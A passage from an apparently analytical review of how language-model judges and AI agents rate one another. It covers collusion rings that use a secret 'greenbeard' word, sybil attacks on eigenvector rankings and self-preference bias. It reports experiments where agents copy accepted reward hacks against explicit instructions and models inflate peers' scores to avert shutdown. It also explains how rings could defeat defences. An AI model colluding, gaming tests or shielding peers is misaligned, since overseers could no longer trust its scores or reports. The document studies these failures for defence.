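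Equal votes worked well in the Language Model Council. Zhao and colleagues asked 102 people to compare answers from nine of the 20 models, and the council's ranking had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. A council of only the smallest models and a council of four top models each reached 0.88. With just nine models to rank, the gap between 0.88 and 0.92 is very small, but there is no sign that restricting the vote to better models helped.

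Weighting seems more useful when some judges are much worse than others. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 chatbots, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to far weaker open models, and compared each ranking with the human one using permutation entropy, which is zero for a perfect match. On Chatbot Arena data, two methods that gave judges equal votes scored 1.27 and 1.39, while one that weighted them by their win rates scored 1.15. The weighted method also did better on two other datasets. Permutation entropy is a crude measure, because a perfectly reversed ranking would also score zero.

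*UPME* (2025) reports a similar result for models that handle images. The ranking was closer to the human ranking when stronger models had more weight than when the weights were reversed. But those weights came from benchmarks that people had designed, so the test doesn't show that peer scores can produce good weights.

### The greenbeard test

Chang and colleagues also tested what happens when some models collude. In evolutionary biology, a greenbeard gene gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them favour others who have it. The equivalent in EigenBench is a model that puts a secret signal in its answers and votes for any answer that contains the signal. Blind judging doesn't prevent this, since the signal is in the text.

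The test began with three honest personas: one neutral, one corporate and one Taoist. Chang and colleagues then added up to five greenbeards, identical copies of GPT 4.1 Mini instructed to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer answers containing it. The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, but the honest personas' scores barely moved relative to one another, even when the greenbeards outnumbered them.

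The stability of the honest personas' scores is limited evidence of robustness, because Chang and colleagues rescaled those scores to keep their average fixed. This hides any score that the honest personas as a group lost to the greenbeards. The greenbeards also didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let the greenbeards dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

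The two-group formula, $g = \varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\delta)$, suggests that strict greenbeards wouldn't need a majority. Suppose honest judges consider a greenbeard half as strong as an honest persona, so they prefer the honest answer two thirds of the time in a choice without ties. The table shows the greenbeards' total share of the score when they prefer each other's answers to honest ones 80% or 99% of the time.

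| Greenbeards joining three honest personas | 80% loyal, equal votes | 80% loyal, eigenvector | 99% loyal, equal votes | 99% loyal, eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 35% | 83% |
| 3 | 57% | 63% | 66% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% | 79% | 99% |

A single strict greenbeard can take 83% of the score because EigenBench's trust matrix includes each judge's trust in its own answers. Eigenfactor, by comparison, excludes a journal's citations to itself. When all judges' votes count equally, the same greenbeard gets 35%, because favoring its own answers can't increase its voting weight. Eigenvector weighting changes the result a great deal when a judge is dishonest, although it has very little effect when they all judge honestly.

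The fitting step may offer some protection. If $d$ is 1, the judges share a single scale of kindness, so the greenbeards can't have a separate one on which the secret word counts as a virtue. But Chang and colleagues choose $d$ by how well it predicts the judges' votes, and a ring that votes predictably for its own members would make a larger $d$ fit better.

In the Language Model Council paper, Zhao and colleagues simulated "adversarial" judges that voted at random, and found that larger councils reduced the damage. This result doesn't cover collusion, because random votes tend to cancel out as the number of judges grows, whereas votes for a partner add up.

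### Which older results carry over

EigenBench without restarts is a symmetric rule, so the theorem that no useful symmetric rule is sybilproof applies if anyone can enter as many models as they like. Every judge rates every entrant, which prevents an attacker from building a separate copy of the network, as in the theorem's proof, but also makes extra identities more useful to the attacker.

Unlike in the earlier examples, adding fake identities in EigenBench draws more trust from honest judges, because they have to divide their trust among all the entrants. If eight honest models rate each fake half as strong as an honest model, they give two fakes a combined 11% of their trust, and 100 fakes 86%.

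Defences such as SumUp rely on trust links from honest participants being scarce. In EigenBench, every entrant gets a link from every honest judge by taking part, because a judge can rate a bad answer low but must still rate it. Counting attack edges therefore offers no protection.

The main defence is the organiser's control over who takes part. This control needs to be strict because EigenBench counts each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate participant, and a new prompt takes almost no effort to write. The organiser's choices also determine how many votes each company gets. In a larger run with 37 models, Chang and colleagues included six from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and one from Microsoft. These are all real products, but a company with six entries could have them rate one another highly, as a ring of six fake participants would.

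The organiser's other choices can affect the ranking. In the Language Model Council, the judges compared every answer with one from Qwen1.5-32B, and the larger Qwen1.5-110B unexpectedly finished ahead of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen1.5-110B had an advantage because it was compared with a smaller model from the same family.

Conferences try to avoid assigning colluding reviewers each other's papers, but when every model judges every other model, colluding models are certain to judge each other. An organiser could prevent models from the same developer from judging one another, much as conferences prevent reviewers from judging their colleagues' papers. This wouldn't stop collusion between models from different developers, and it would also remove honest judgements.

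EigenTrust's spies uploaded good files to earn trust and then endorsed bad partners. In much the same way, a model in EigenBench could give kind answers, earn a high weight and then vote for a less kind partner. The greenbeard test didn't cover this case, because the same personas gave the marked answers and cast the dishonest votes.

### Restarting at human judgements

The paper includes an option that breaks the symmetry. With some probability, the random walk ignores the current judge and picks the next one according to a person's judgements. If $h^k$ is the row of trust that person $k$ gives to the models, and $p_k$ is the weight on that person, the scores satisfy

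$$t = \Big(1-\sum_k p_k\Big)\,tT + \sum_k p_k h^k.$$

This is the usual restart equation, with $\alpha$ equal to the sum of the $p_k$ and the starting distribution $s$ equal to the weighted average of the people's judgements. The trusted seeds are judgements instead of participants, so nobody has to decide in advance which models are honest.

Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, using a range of weights. They presented it as a way to combine human and model opinions, and didn't run the greenbeard test with it. Without restarts, the models' scores generally fell between those the two people gave.

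The two-group formula shows how much protection to expect. In the earlier examples, honest seeds gave the dishonest group nothing. But people judging answers will give every entrant some trust, so the group's share of the restarts, $\sigma$, is above zero. Suppose people judge as the honest models do, so that $\sigma = \varepsilon$, and the ring gives outsiders nothing, so that $\delta = 0$. The formula then gives

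$$\frac{g}{1-g} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If everyone judged honestly, the ratio of the ring's score to the honest models' score would be $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Collusion can therefore multiply the ratio by at most $1/\alpha$, however many members the ring has. At $\alpha$ = 0.15 the limit is 6.7, or about 330 Elo points. At $\alpha$ = 0.5 it is 2, or 120 points, which is still slightly more than the gap between the first and last models on kindness.

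The next table applies this to five greenbeards and three honest personas, giving the ratio of each greenbeard's score to each honest persona's. With honest judgement alone, the ratio would be 0.5.

| Weight on human judgements (α) | 80% loyal | 99% loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The human judgements have to carry about half the weight just to bring the strict greenbeards level with the honest personas.

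The limit applies to the ring's total score, so a ring can help one member more by concentrating its votes. For example, a group might contain eight honest models, a spy whose answers are as good as theirs, and a partner whose answers are half as strong. The spy and the partner give all their trust to the partner. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the partner scores twice as much as any honest model, which is four times the score its answers merit, while the spy scores the same as an honest model. If the organiser doesn't count votes for a model's own answers, the partner's score falls to about 1.4 times an honest model's.

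Human restarts also require people to judge the answers of each new model that joins. In the human comparison, each person made about 50 judgements per model. At that rate, covering the 37 models in the larger run would take about 1,850 judgements per person. The people would also need to be good at spotting the ring's weaker answers. If they rated those answers as highly as the honest models' answers, restarting at their judgements would still limit the gain from collusion, but it would not push the ring below the honest models.

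## Shared bias among model judges

EigenBench's greenbeards favoured one another because they were prompted to. Ordinary models may do something similar without being prompted, since their developers train them on much of the same text and reward similar styles. Even if every judge votes sincerely, their votes can concentrate on the same undeserving answers, as a collusion ring's do.

### Judges and their own answers

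In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

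All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap was about the same (1.26) when the judges had no scoring criteria, and fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 when they ranked simulated consultations with patients.

Some of this could be noise. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers in the middle on average, which looks like self-preference if the other judges put them last. That may explain the small gaps for the two Qwen models, whose answers came last. It can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers came second overall. Random ranking would have put them lower than the other judges did, but Terra put them 2.22 places higher.

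Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object more broadly that a judge that got a question wrong is likely to be confused about which answer is right, so it may vote for its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own work. They repeated four earlier studies with a control that compared the judge's votes for its own wrong answer with its votes for another model's equally wrong answer. Confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

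The remaining bias was larger in some bigger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters had none, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had biases of 5, 9 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

A self-preferring judge can gain a lot in an eigenvector ranking that counts a judge's trust in its own answers, as EigenBench does. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing answers, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7 out of eight, close to the middle. If one of eight equally good models judged itself as Sol does and the other seven were unbiased, it would give itself about 55% of its trust under the Bradley–Terry model. The two-group formula, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.125 and $\delta$ = 0.45, gives that model 22% of the total score instead of its fair share of 12.5%. If every judge's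 vote counted equally, it would get 18%.

If all eight judges were equally biased towards themselves, the gains would cancel out. The organiser can also remove the problem by ignoring each judge's votes for itself, as Eigenfactor does with self-citations.

### Relatives and models with similar errors

Even when a ranking ignores self-votes, judges may still favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) measured this preference in four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge rated its own output.

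Awuni and colleagues measured bias by taking one family's answers at a time and comparing how much its own judge and the other three judges supported them. By this measure, the average bias across the four families was 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Qwen and Yi were equally biased, at 7.6 points. Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost neutral when each judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for the other families, but that comparison mostly reflects which family writes better answers.

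Text from related models was also about twice as predictable to judges, per word, as other text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity may therefore cause much of the bias, though good writing could also be easier to predict.

A bias of this size is too weak to make a model family an effective ring. Suppose four of eight equally good models belong to one family, and its judges prefer family answers 56.7% of the time while the other four judges are neutral. The family then gets 53.6% of the eigenvector score, compared with 53.3% if all votes counted equally. The bias itself amounts to about 25 Elo points, but the eigenvector weighting adds almost nothing to it because the family still gives outsiders 43% of its trust, whereas a ring gains by giving them almost none.

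The resemblance between models extends well beyond families. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

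Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84 across all the models. More accurate models tend to be more similar to good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. This needn't be favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the wrong answer as right, whoever wrote it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

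### How many judges a panel is worth

When judges make the same mistakes, adding more of them provides less new information than it seems to. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

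The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer models are more accurate judges, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a separate panel of ten smaller judges, treating every vote as independent made the difference between two systems look statistically significant in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found no significant difference.

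### Rewarding judges for discrimination

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, propose giving better judges more weight without checking any of their answers. Their model, published in January, sets the probability that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ at

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}},$$

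where $s_i$ is the quality of model $i$ and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's discrimination. A judge with a high $\gamma_k$ consistently prefers the models at the top of the ranking, while one with a $\gamma_k$ near zero votes almost at random. The method estimates all the qualities and discriminations together from the votes, and a judge's votes count in proportion to its $\gamma_k$.

This weighting works well when the main problem is noise. In a pool of six weaker judges and two stronger ones, one judge got a $\gamma$ of 0.05 and another 3.5. The weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, although that reference came from the same method applied to all the data. In a fairer test against human votes from Chatbot Arena, the correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

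Xu and colleagues point out that $\gamma$ measures discrimination relative to the ranking the method has learned, which may differ from the true one. They also assume that judges err independently given quality and discrimination, and leave shared biases to later work.

A small example shows why that assumption matters. If every judge compares every pair equally often and the votes aren't too one-sided, fitting the model is approximately an eigenvector calculation. Each judge's weight is then proportional to its total agreement with all the judges, itself included, where agreement with each judge counts in proportion to that judge's weight.

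In a simple example, six judges give scores that depend equally on a model's real quality and on an irrelevant bias. Three judges share the same bias, such as a preference for long answers, and the other three each have a different one. The agreement between two judges is 1 if they share only their response to quality and 2 if they also share a bias, so each judge's agreement with itself is 2.

Starting from equal weights, each judge with the shared bias scores 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9, and each of the others scores 2 + 5 × 1 = 7. Repeating the calculation with these new weights gives 75 and 55, and with further repetition the ratio between the two weights settles at 1.39. All six judges are equally accurate, but the three that share a bias each get 39% more weight than the others because they agree more with one another. Their bias enters the final ranking at 58% of its full strength, compared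 with 50% under equal votes.

The problem worsens if the shared bias is stronger: when its variance doubles, the three judges that share it become the least accurate in the group but get 2.1 times as much weight as the others. Collecting more votes reduces the method's estimated uncertainty but leaves the ranking just as distorted.

The bias in this example is also realistic. In the medical test, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places on average.

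### What judges and agents learn from one another

The judges discussed so far work separately. In many systems, models also read one another's work, which could make their errors more alike or add new ones.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether seeing other responses changes how judges rate an answer. A model answered a question, read six made-up responses attributed to other people, and answered again. Six judges then rated the new answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once alongside the six responses. Since the judges rated the same answer both times, any consistent change in the rating came from the judge.

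On questions about common misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six responses were correct and lower ones when all six were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen's ratings barely changed. An operator therefore couldn't correct for this effect by adjusting every judge's ratings in the same way.

The four open-weight judges agreed little, even without seeing the responses. Their Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.235. These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they struggled with the task itself. The gap between their average ratings for known right and known wrong answers was 1.59 points, and it rose to 3.30 when the judges were given the correct answer.

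Low agreement among judges doesn't show that they are independent, because random noise makes them disagree more often without removing the mistakes they share. Hossain and colleagues' panel of ten had low agreement ($\alpha$ = 0.20) but was equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

Agents that do the work can influence one another far more strongly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault or submit honest code, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

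Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no accept or reject labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

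An operator who tested four such agents separately and assumed they would fail independently would expect all four to cheat in about one in 40,000 cases. After all four have seen an accepted cheat, they all cheat in about 78% of cases, even if they have no further contact.

But the effect isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The agents in these experiments were writing code, so the results don't show whether a dishonest verdict would spread the same way among judges. They do show that testing models one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will fail together.

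Models can also favour another model to protect it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models sometimes inflate another model's score when a low score would get that model shut down, although a replication found that they protected human peers about as much as model peers.

### How much the remedies help

Hiding who wrote the answers does little when the bias comes from the text. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference was slightly higher when judges couldn't see who wrote the answers (1.24 places) than when they could (1.15). Disguising the style is more promising. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms. But when they removed more of the differences in style, the preference returned, which suggests that judges also respond to the content.

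Hiding the judges' work from one another should help more. In Vaid's experiments, agents couldn't copy a cheat they hadn't seen. When agents have to share their work, warnings from honest teammates can help. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case.

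Diverse panels reduce shared error if the models differ in more than their developer. Keeping only the best judge from each family made Kohli's panel slightly less independent, reducing it from 2.2 effective judges to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues had more success by mixing leading models with smaller open-weight ones. They tested their panels on RewardBench, a general set of answer pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

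| Panel | Effective judges, general | Majority correct, general | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the five weaker models doubled the effective number of judges, but the three best models did better alone on the general questions. The mixed panel did best on the safety questions, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the others. Diversity therefore seems most useful on questions that are hard for the best judges.

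The mix of judges also matters when judges and candidates come from the same model families. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

Statistical corrections are meant to discount votes that come from the same source. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates which judges tend to vote together, so that their agreement isn't counted several times. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences that affect several judges at once, and Kohli cites error reductions of up to 25% for this approach. Kohli is sceptical that such methods can go much further. In Kohli's tests of simpler weighting methods, the best stable one closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

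The votes alone also can't show why some judges agree. In the example with six judges, the three that vote alike might share a bias toward long answers, or they might be the only ones competent in the subject. Discounting their agreement helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires some answers whose quality is already known.

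## AI agents that rate one another

An organiser decides which models take part in EigenBench. Some developers now propose open networks in which anyone can enter an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. The agents hire one another or check one another's work, and their ratings decide who gets jobs and pay. As in file-sharing networks, one operator can enter many agents. Unlike most file-sharing software, the agents can also study the scoring rule and adapt to it.

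### Fortytwo's discount for mutual support

*FORTYTWO* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network designed by the company Fortytwo, in which each agent answers a question and then judges the others' answers. Each agent compares randomly chosen pairs of answers, never including its own, and writes a short explanation of each choice. The network uses a Bradley–Terry model to combine the comparisons, weighting each judge by its reputation.

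An agent gains reputation when its answers win and when its comparisons match the final ranking. Judges therefore gain influence by agreeing with a result they help decide, as raters do on Community Notes.

New agents must first pass test questions, and an agent whose reputation falls too far must take the tests again, so each extra identity takes computing power. But one good model can pass the tests for every identity unless all the identities take them at the same time, as Douceur required.

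The company tested the method with 35 agents built from three open-weight models. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the network got 85.9% right, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. Reputation contributed little to this gain, since removing the reputation weights in a separate comparison lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 83.2%. When up to 30% of the agents gave random or hostile rankings, accuracy stayed above 70%, close to the majority vote's accuracy with honest agents. The test used real models and real questions, but the company configured all the agents, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would work if anyone could add agents.

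To limit collusion, Larin and colleagues record how often agent $i$ ranks agent $j$ in the top half, written $c_{ij}$. Random rankings would put $j$ there slightly more than half the time. If $c_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, typically 1.2 times the random rate, the network multiplies the weight for that pair by

$$e^{-\lambda(c_{ij}-\tau)},$$

with $\lambda$ between 10 and 20. With 35 agents, the random rate is 51% and the threshold is 62%. At $\lambda$ = 10, a colluder who always puts a partner in the top half keeps only 2% of the weight. A colluder who does so 60% of the time keeps all of it, and can save this support for the questions that pay best.

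The discount also affects honest judges. If an agent's answers are good, honest judges might put them in the top half 90% of the time, and the formula would then cut the weight for each of those judge-agent pairs to 6%. This happens because the formula compares each judge with chance instead of with the other judges of the same agent. CIDRE, which detects citation rings, reduces this problem by using a separate baseline for each pair of journals.

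Larin and colleagues don't report a test of the discount on its own. They say fake identities lose money in their simulations, provided the entry tests cost far more than normal operation. But their published revenue formula leaves out the threshold. At $\lambda$ = 10, two identities that rank each other exactly as often as chance predicts would lose more than 99% of their pay. The formula therefore makes a second identity unprofitable even when the two don't collude.

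### Ranking agents by use and competence

Links between web pages are public, but agents' records of whom they hired, and how well the work went, are mostly private. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose that each agent regularly report how many jobs it gave to every other agent, how many succeeded, and their quality, speed, cost and risk. Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, uses these reports to build two trust matrices, one for use and one for competence. It calculates a PageRank-style score from each, $x_j$ for use and $y_j$ for competence, and combines them as

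$$r_j \propto x_j^{\,p}\,y_j^{\,1-p}.$$

Because the scores are multiplied, an agent needs both use and competence to rank highly. At $p$ = 1 the ranking depends only on use, and at $p$ = 0 it depends only on competence.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh wrote in 2025 that no large group of interacting agents yet produced standardised reports, so they tested this in simulation. They added a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that preferred to call one another. The table gives the range across three types of task.

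| Ranking | Clique's share of total score | True competence of the top ten other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Use alone | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| Use and competence combined | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence alone | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |

The other simulations had 100 agents. If this one did too, equal shares would have given the clique 5–10%, so even the ranking by use alone overrated it only moderately. A more determined clique could score much higher. The researchers prove an upper limit on a clique's use score, but at a restart probability of 0.15, that limit is 86.5% for a clique with 10% of the agents.

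The simulated clique's members also inflated only the number of calls. The simulation drew each job's outcome from the agent's real ability and recorded it accurately, whereas a real ring would report that every job had succeeded. The proposed safeguards include signed reports, optional confirmation by the agent that did the work, and audits of 1–5% of the records. A signature proves only who filed a report, and two colluding agents would confirm each other's figures. Only the audits might catch false reports, and the simulation didn't include them.

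Inflated call counts can raise competence scores even when the reports are accurate, because the algorithm multiplies the value of each agent's work by the number of calls. If a clique member makes 90 calls to its partners and 10 to outsiders, and the outsiders' work is worth twice as much per call, the partners still receive 90/(90 + 20), or 82%, of that member's competence trust. The researchers' proof that combining the scores limits a clique assumes that collusion leaves the competence matrix unchanged, but under their own formula collusion can change it.

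### Trust earned on one topic and spent on another

An agent that writes good code may be careless or dishonest when reviewing someone else's. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated attackers who exploit this difference. The attackers first did good work in code generation and praised one another, then moved to code review and security, where they did bad work. Spies helped transfer their reputation to the new topic, and extra fake identities joined that topic during the attack.

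The simulation had 100 agents and five topics. For each request, the network drew eight candidates and chose one using the trust scores, if there were any. The researchers compared their design, MG-EigenTrust, with simpler options.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice, no trust scores | 21.8% |
| One EigenTrust ranking for all topics | 37.6% |
| A separate EigenTrust ranking for each topic | 21.6% |
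| Full MG-EigenTrust | 2.9% |
| MG-EigenTrust without forfeited deposits | 33.3% |

The single ranking did worse than random choice because it sent more review work to the attackers. Suppose two of the eight candidates are attackers. Random choice picks one of them 25% of the time. If each attacker has twice the trust of each honest candidate, and the network chooses in proportion to trust, it picks an attacker 40% of the time. The scores accurately reflected the attackers' past coding, but the network used them to predict who would review well.

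The EigenTrust baseline was reasonable. With five honest trusted seeds, it kept an ordinary single-topic attack's success rate to 3.9%, compared with 14.1% for random choice. When uniform restarts replaced those seeds, the rate was 23.0%.

Ranking agents separately in each topic stops attackers from carrying trust between topics, but here it did no better than random choice. It also makes honest agents build trust from scratch in each new topic. MG-EigenTrust lets an agent bring some reputation from similar topics, and reduces that reputation if the agent's record varies widely. An honest agent entering a new topic started with about eight times as much trust as under separate rankings.

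The same sharing helped the attackers, since code generation and code review are closely related. When the researchers stopped taking deposits away from proven cheats but kept the rest of the design, the attack success rate rose to 33.3%, well above the rate for random choice. Removing the check for inconsistent behaviour or the weighting by topic similarity made almost no difference. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the forfeited deposits, although the other two features might matter more in attacks between less similar topics.

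### What deposits require

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable even when the ranking is wrong. Suppose bad work earns an attacker $b$, and with probability $q$ someone proves the work is bad and the attacker forfeits a deposit $D$. Cheating then loses money on average when $qD > b$. In the main simulation, the attackers' return on investment was 652% under the single EigenTrust ranking and −80% under MG-EigenTrust.

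Zhang and colleagues assumed that a separate system could supply verified proof of fraud, and they varied how often bad work produced such proof. When 25% of bad work did, the attack success rate was 8.7% and attackers made a small profit. At 50%, attackers lost about half of what they had invested. So partial detection can protect users even when it doesn't make attacks unprofitable.

Misconduct is hard to prove in much of the work that agents do. A network can show that an agent signed two contradictory statements, but it is harder to show that an agent deliberately overlooked a security flaw. In such cases, a person or model has to judge the work, and attackers may try to influence that judge instead of the ranking.

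Wrongful penalties are another problem. MG-EigenTrust detected 95% of attackers, but its false-positive rate was 55%. At these rates, if 20 of 100 agents were attackers, it would flag 19 attackers and 44 honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say that a real network would need better thresholds, a way to appeal, and human or institutional oversight of serious penalties.

Deposits also favor richer participants. In MG-EigenTrust, an agent with a larger deposit receives a larger share of the restarts, so an attacker can buy some initial trust. This weakens the design's protection unless the network reliably catches the attacker later.

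The researchers built a prototype of one related component, which lets an agent prove that it is running the code its owner registered. Producing a proof took about 50 seconds for one kilobyte of data and about three minutes for 16 kilobytes, while checking it took less than a tenth of a second. The proof can stop an owner from secretly replacing a trusted agent with another, but it can't show whether the registered agent judges honestly.

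To test any of these rankings in a live marketplace, researchers would need records of who hired whom, how they rated the work, and which jobs later proved bad. Maze's logs recorded only who hired whom, but even they revealed failures that simulations had missed. The marketplace would also need to keep the ratings it excluded, so that researchers could tell how often those ratings came from honest agents.

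### Robust averaging

Other networks try to limit the effect of false ratings when they combine the scores. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) tested this for a network that pays language models according to the scores their answers receive. The researchers work at DGrid AI, which develops such networks. Their simulation used recorded scores from five evaluators for 2,000 answers to reading questions and requests for news summaries. The evaluators were small models that compared each answer with a reference answer.

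Using the median of the five scores instead of the mean raised the correlation with the researchers' measure of quality from 0.58 to 0.75. That measure was word overlap with the reference, which is a poor guide to summary quality. The median limited the effect of one evaluator that tended to give worse answers higher scores (a correlation of −0.49), but the test included no attackers.

The researchers then made some of the evaluators malicious. The table shows how the answering models' average pay changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious and each answer received three scores.

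| Attack | Mean | Median | Mean with trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Make occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median did worse against the last two attacks because only one evaluator was honest. At least two of the three scores were always malicious, so the median always fell within the range of the malicious scores. The mean included the honest score whenever that evaluator took part. The researchers also tried a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores. With three scores, this leaves only the median, so the results were identical.

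Even an honest majority can be outvoted when panels are small. If two of five evaluators are malicious and the network draws three at random, the two will form a majority on 30% of panels, whereas they would always be outnumbered if all five scored every answer.

Trust weights made almost no difference. After each round, the network multiplied an evaluator's weight by

$$1+\eta\,(0.5-d),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ is the distance between its score and the consensus, as a fraction of the ten-point scale. An evaluator therefore lost trust only if it was more than five points away. In the test without attackers, average distances ranged from 0.9 to 2.1 points, so nearly every evaluator could keep gaining trust until it reached the maximum. An attacker who took two points off every score would often have gained trust too.

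A stricter threshold would separate the evaluators more, but it could also penalise honest ones. As Tian and colleagues point out, the evaluators help form the consensus that determines their own weights. If most of them are malicious, the honest one is furthest from the consensus and loses trust fastest.

### Peer scores as a training signal

So far, a wrong weight has affected who gets work or pay, and an operator who found the mistake could recalculate the ranking. The mistake becomes harder to undo when developers train models on the scores. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained ten models this way in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*. All ten were versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had first trained on different data.

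In each duel, two models answer the same prompt and the other eight score both answers out of ten. The system averages the scores, weighting each judge by its reputation $R_k$:

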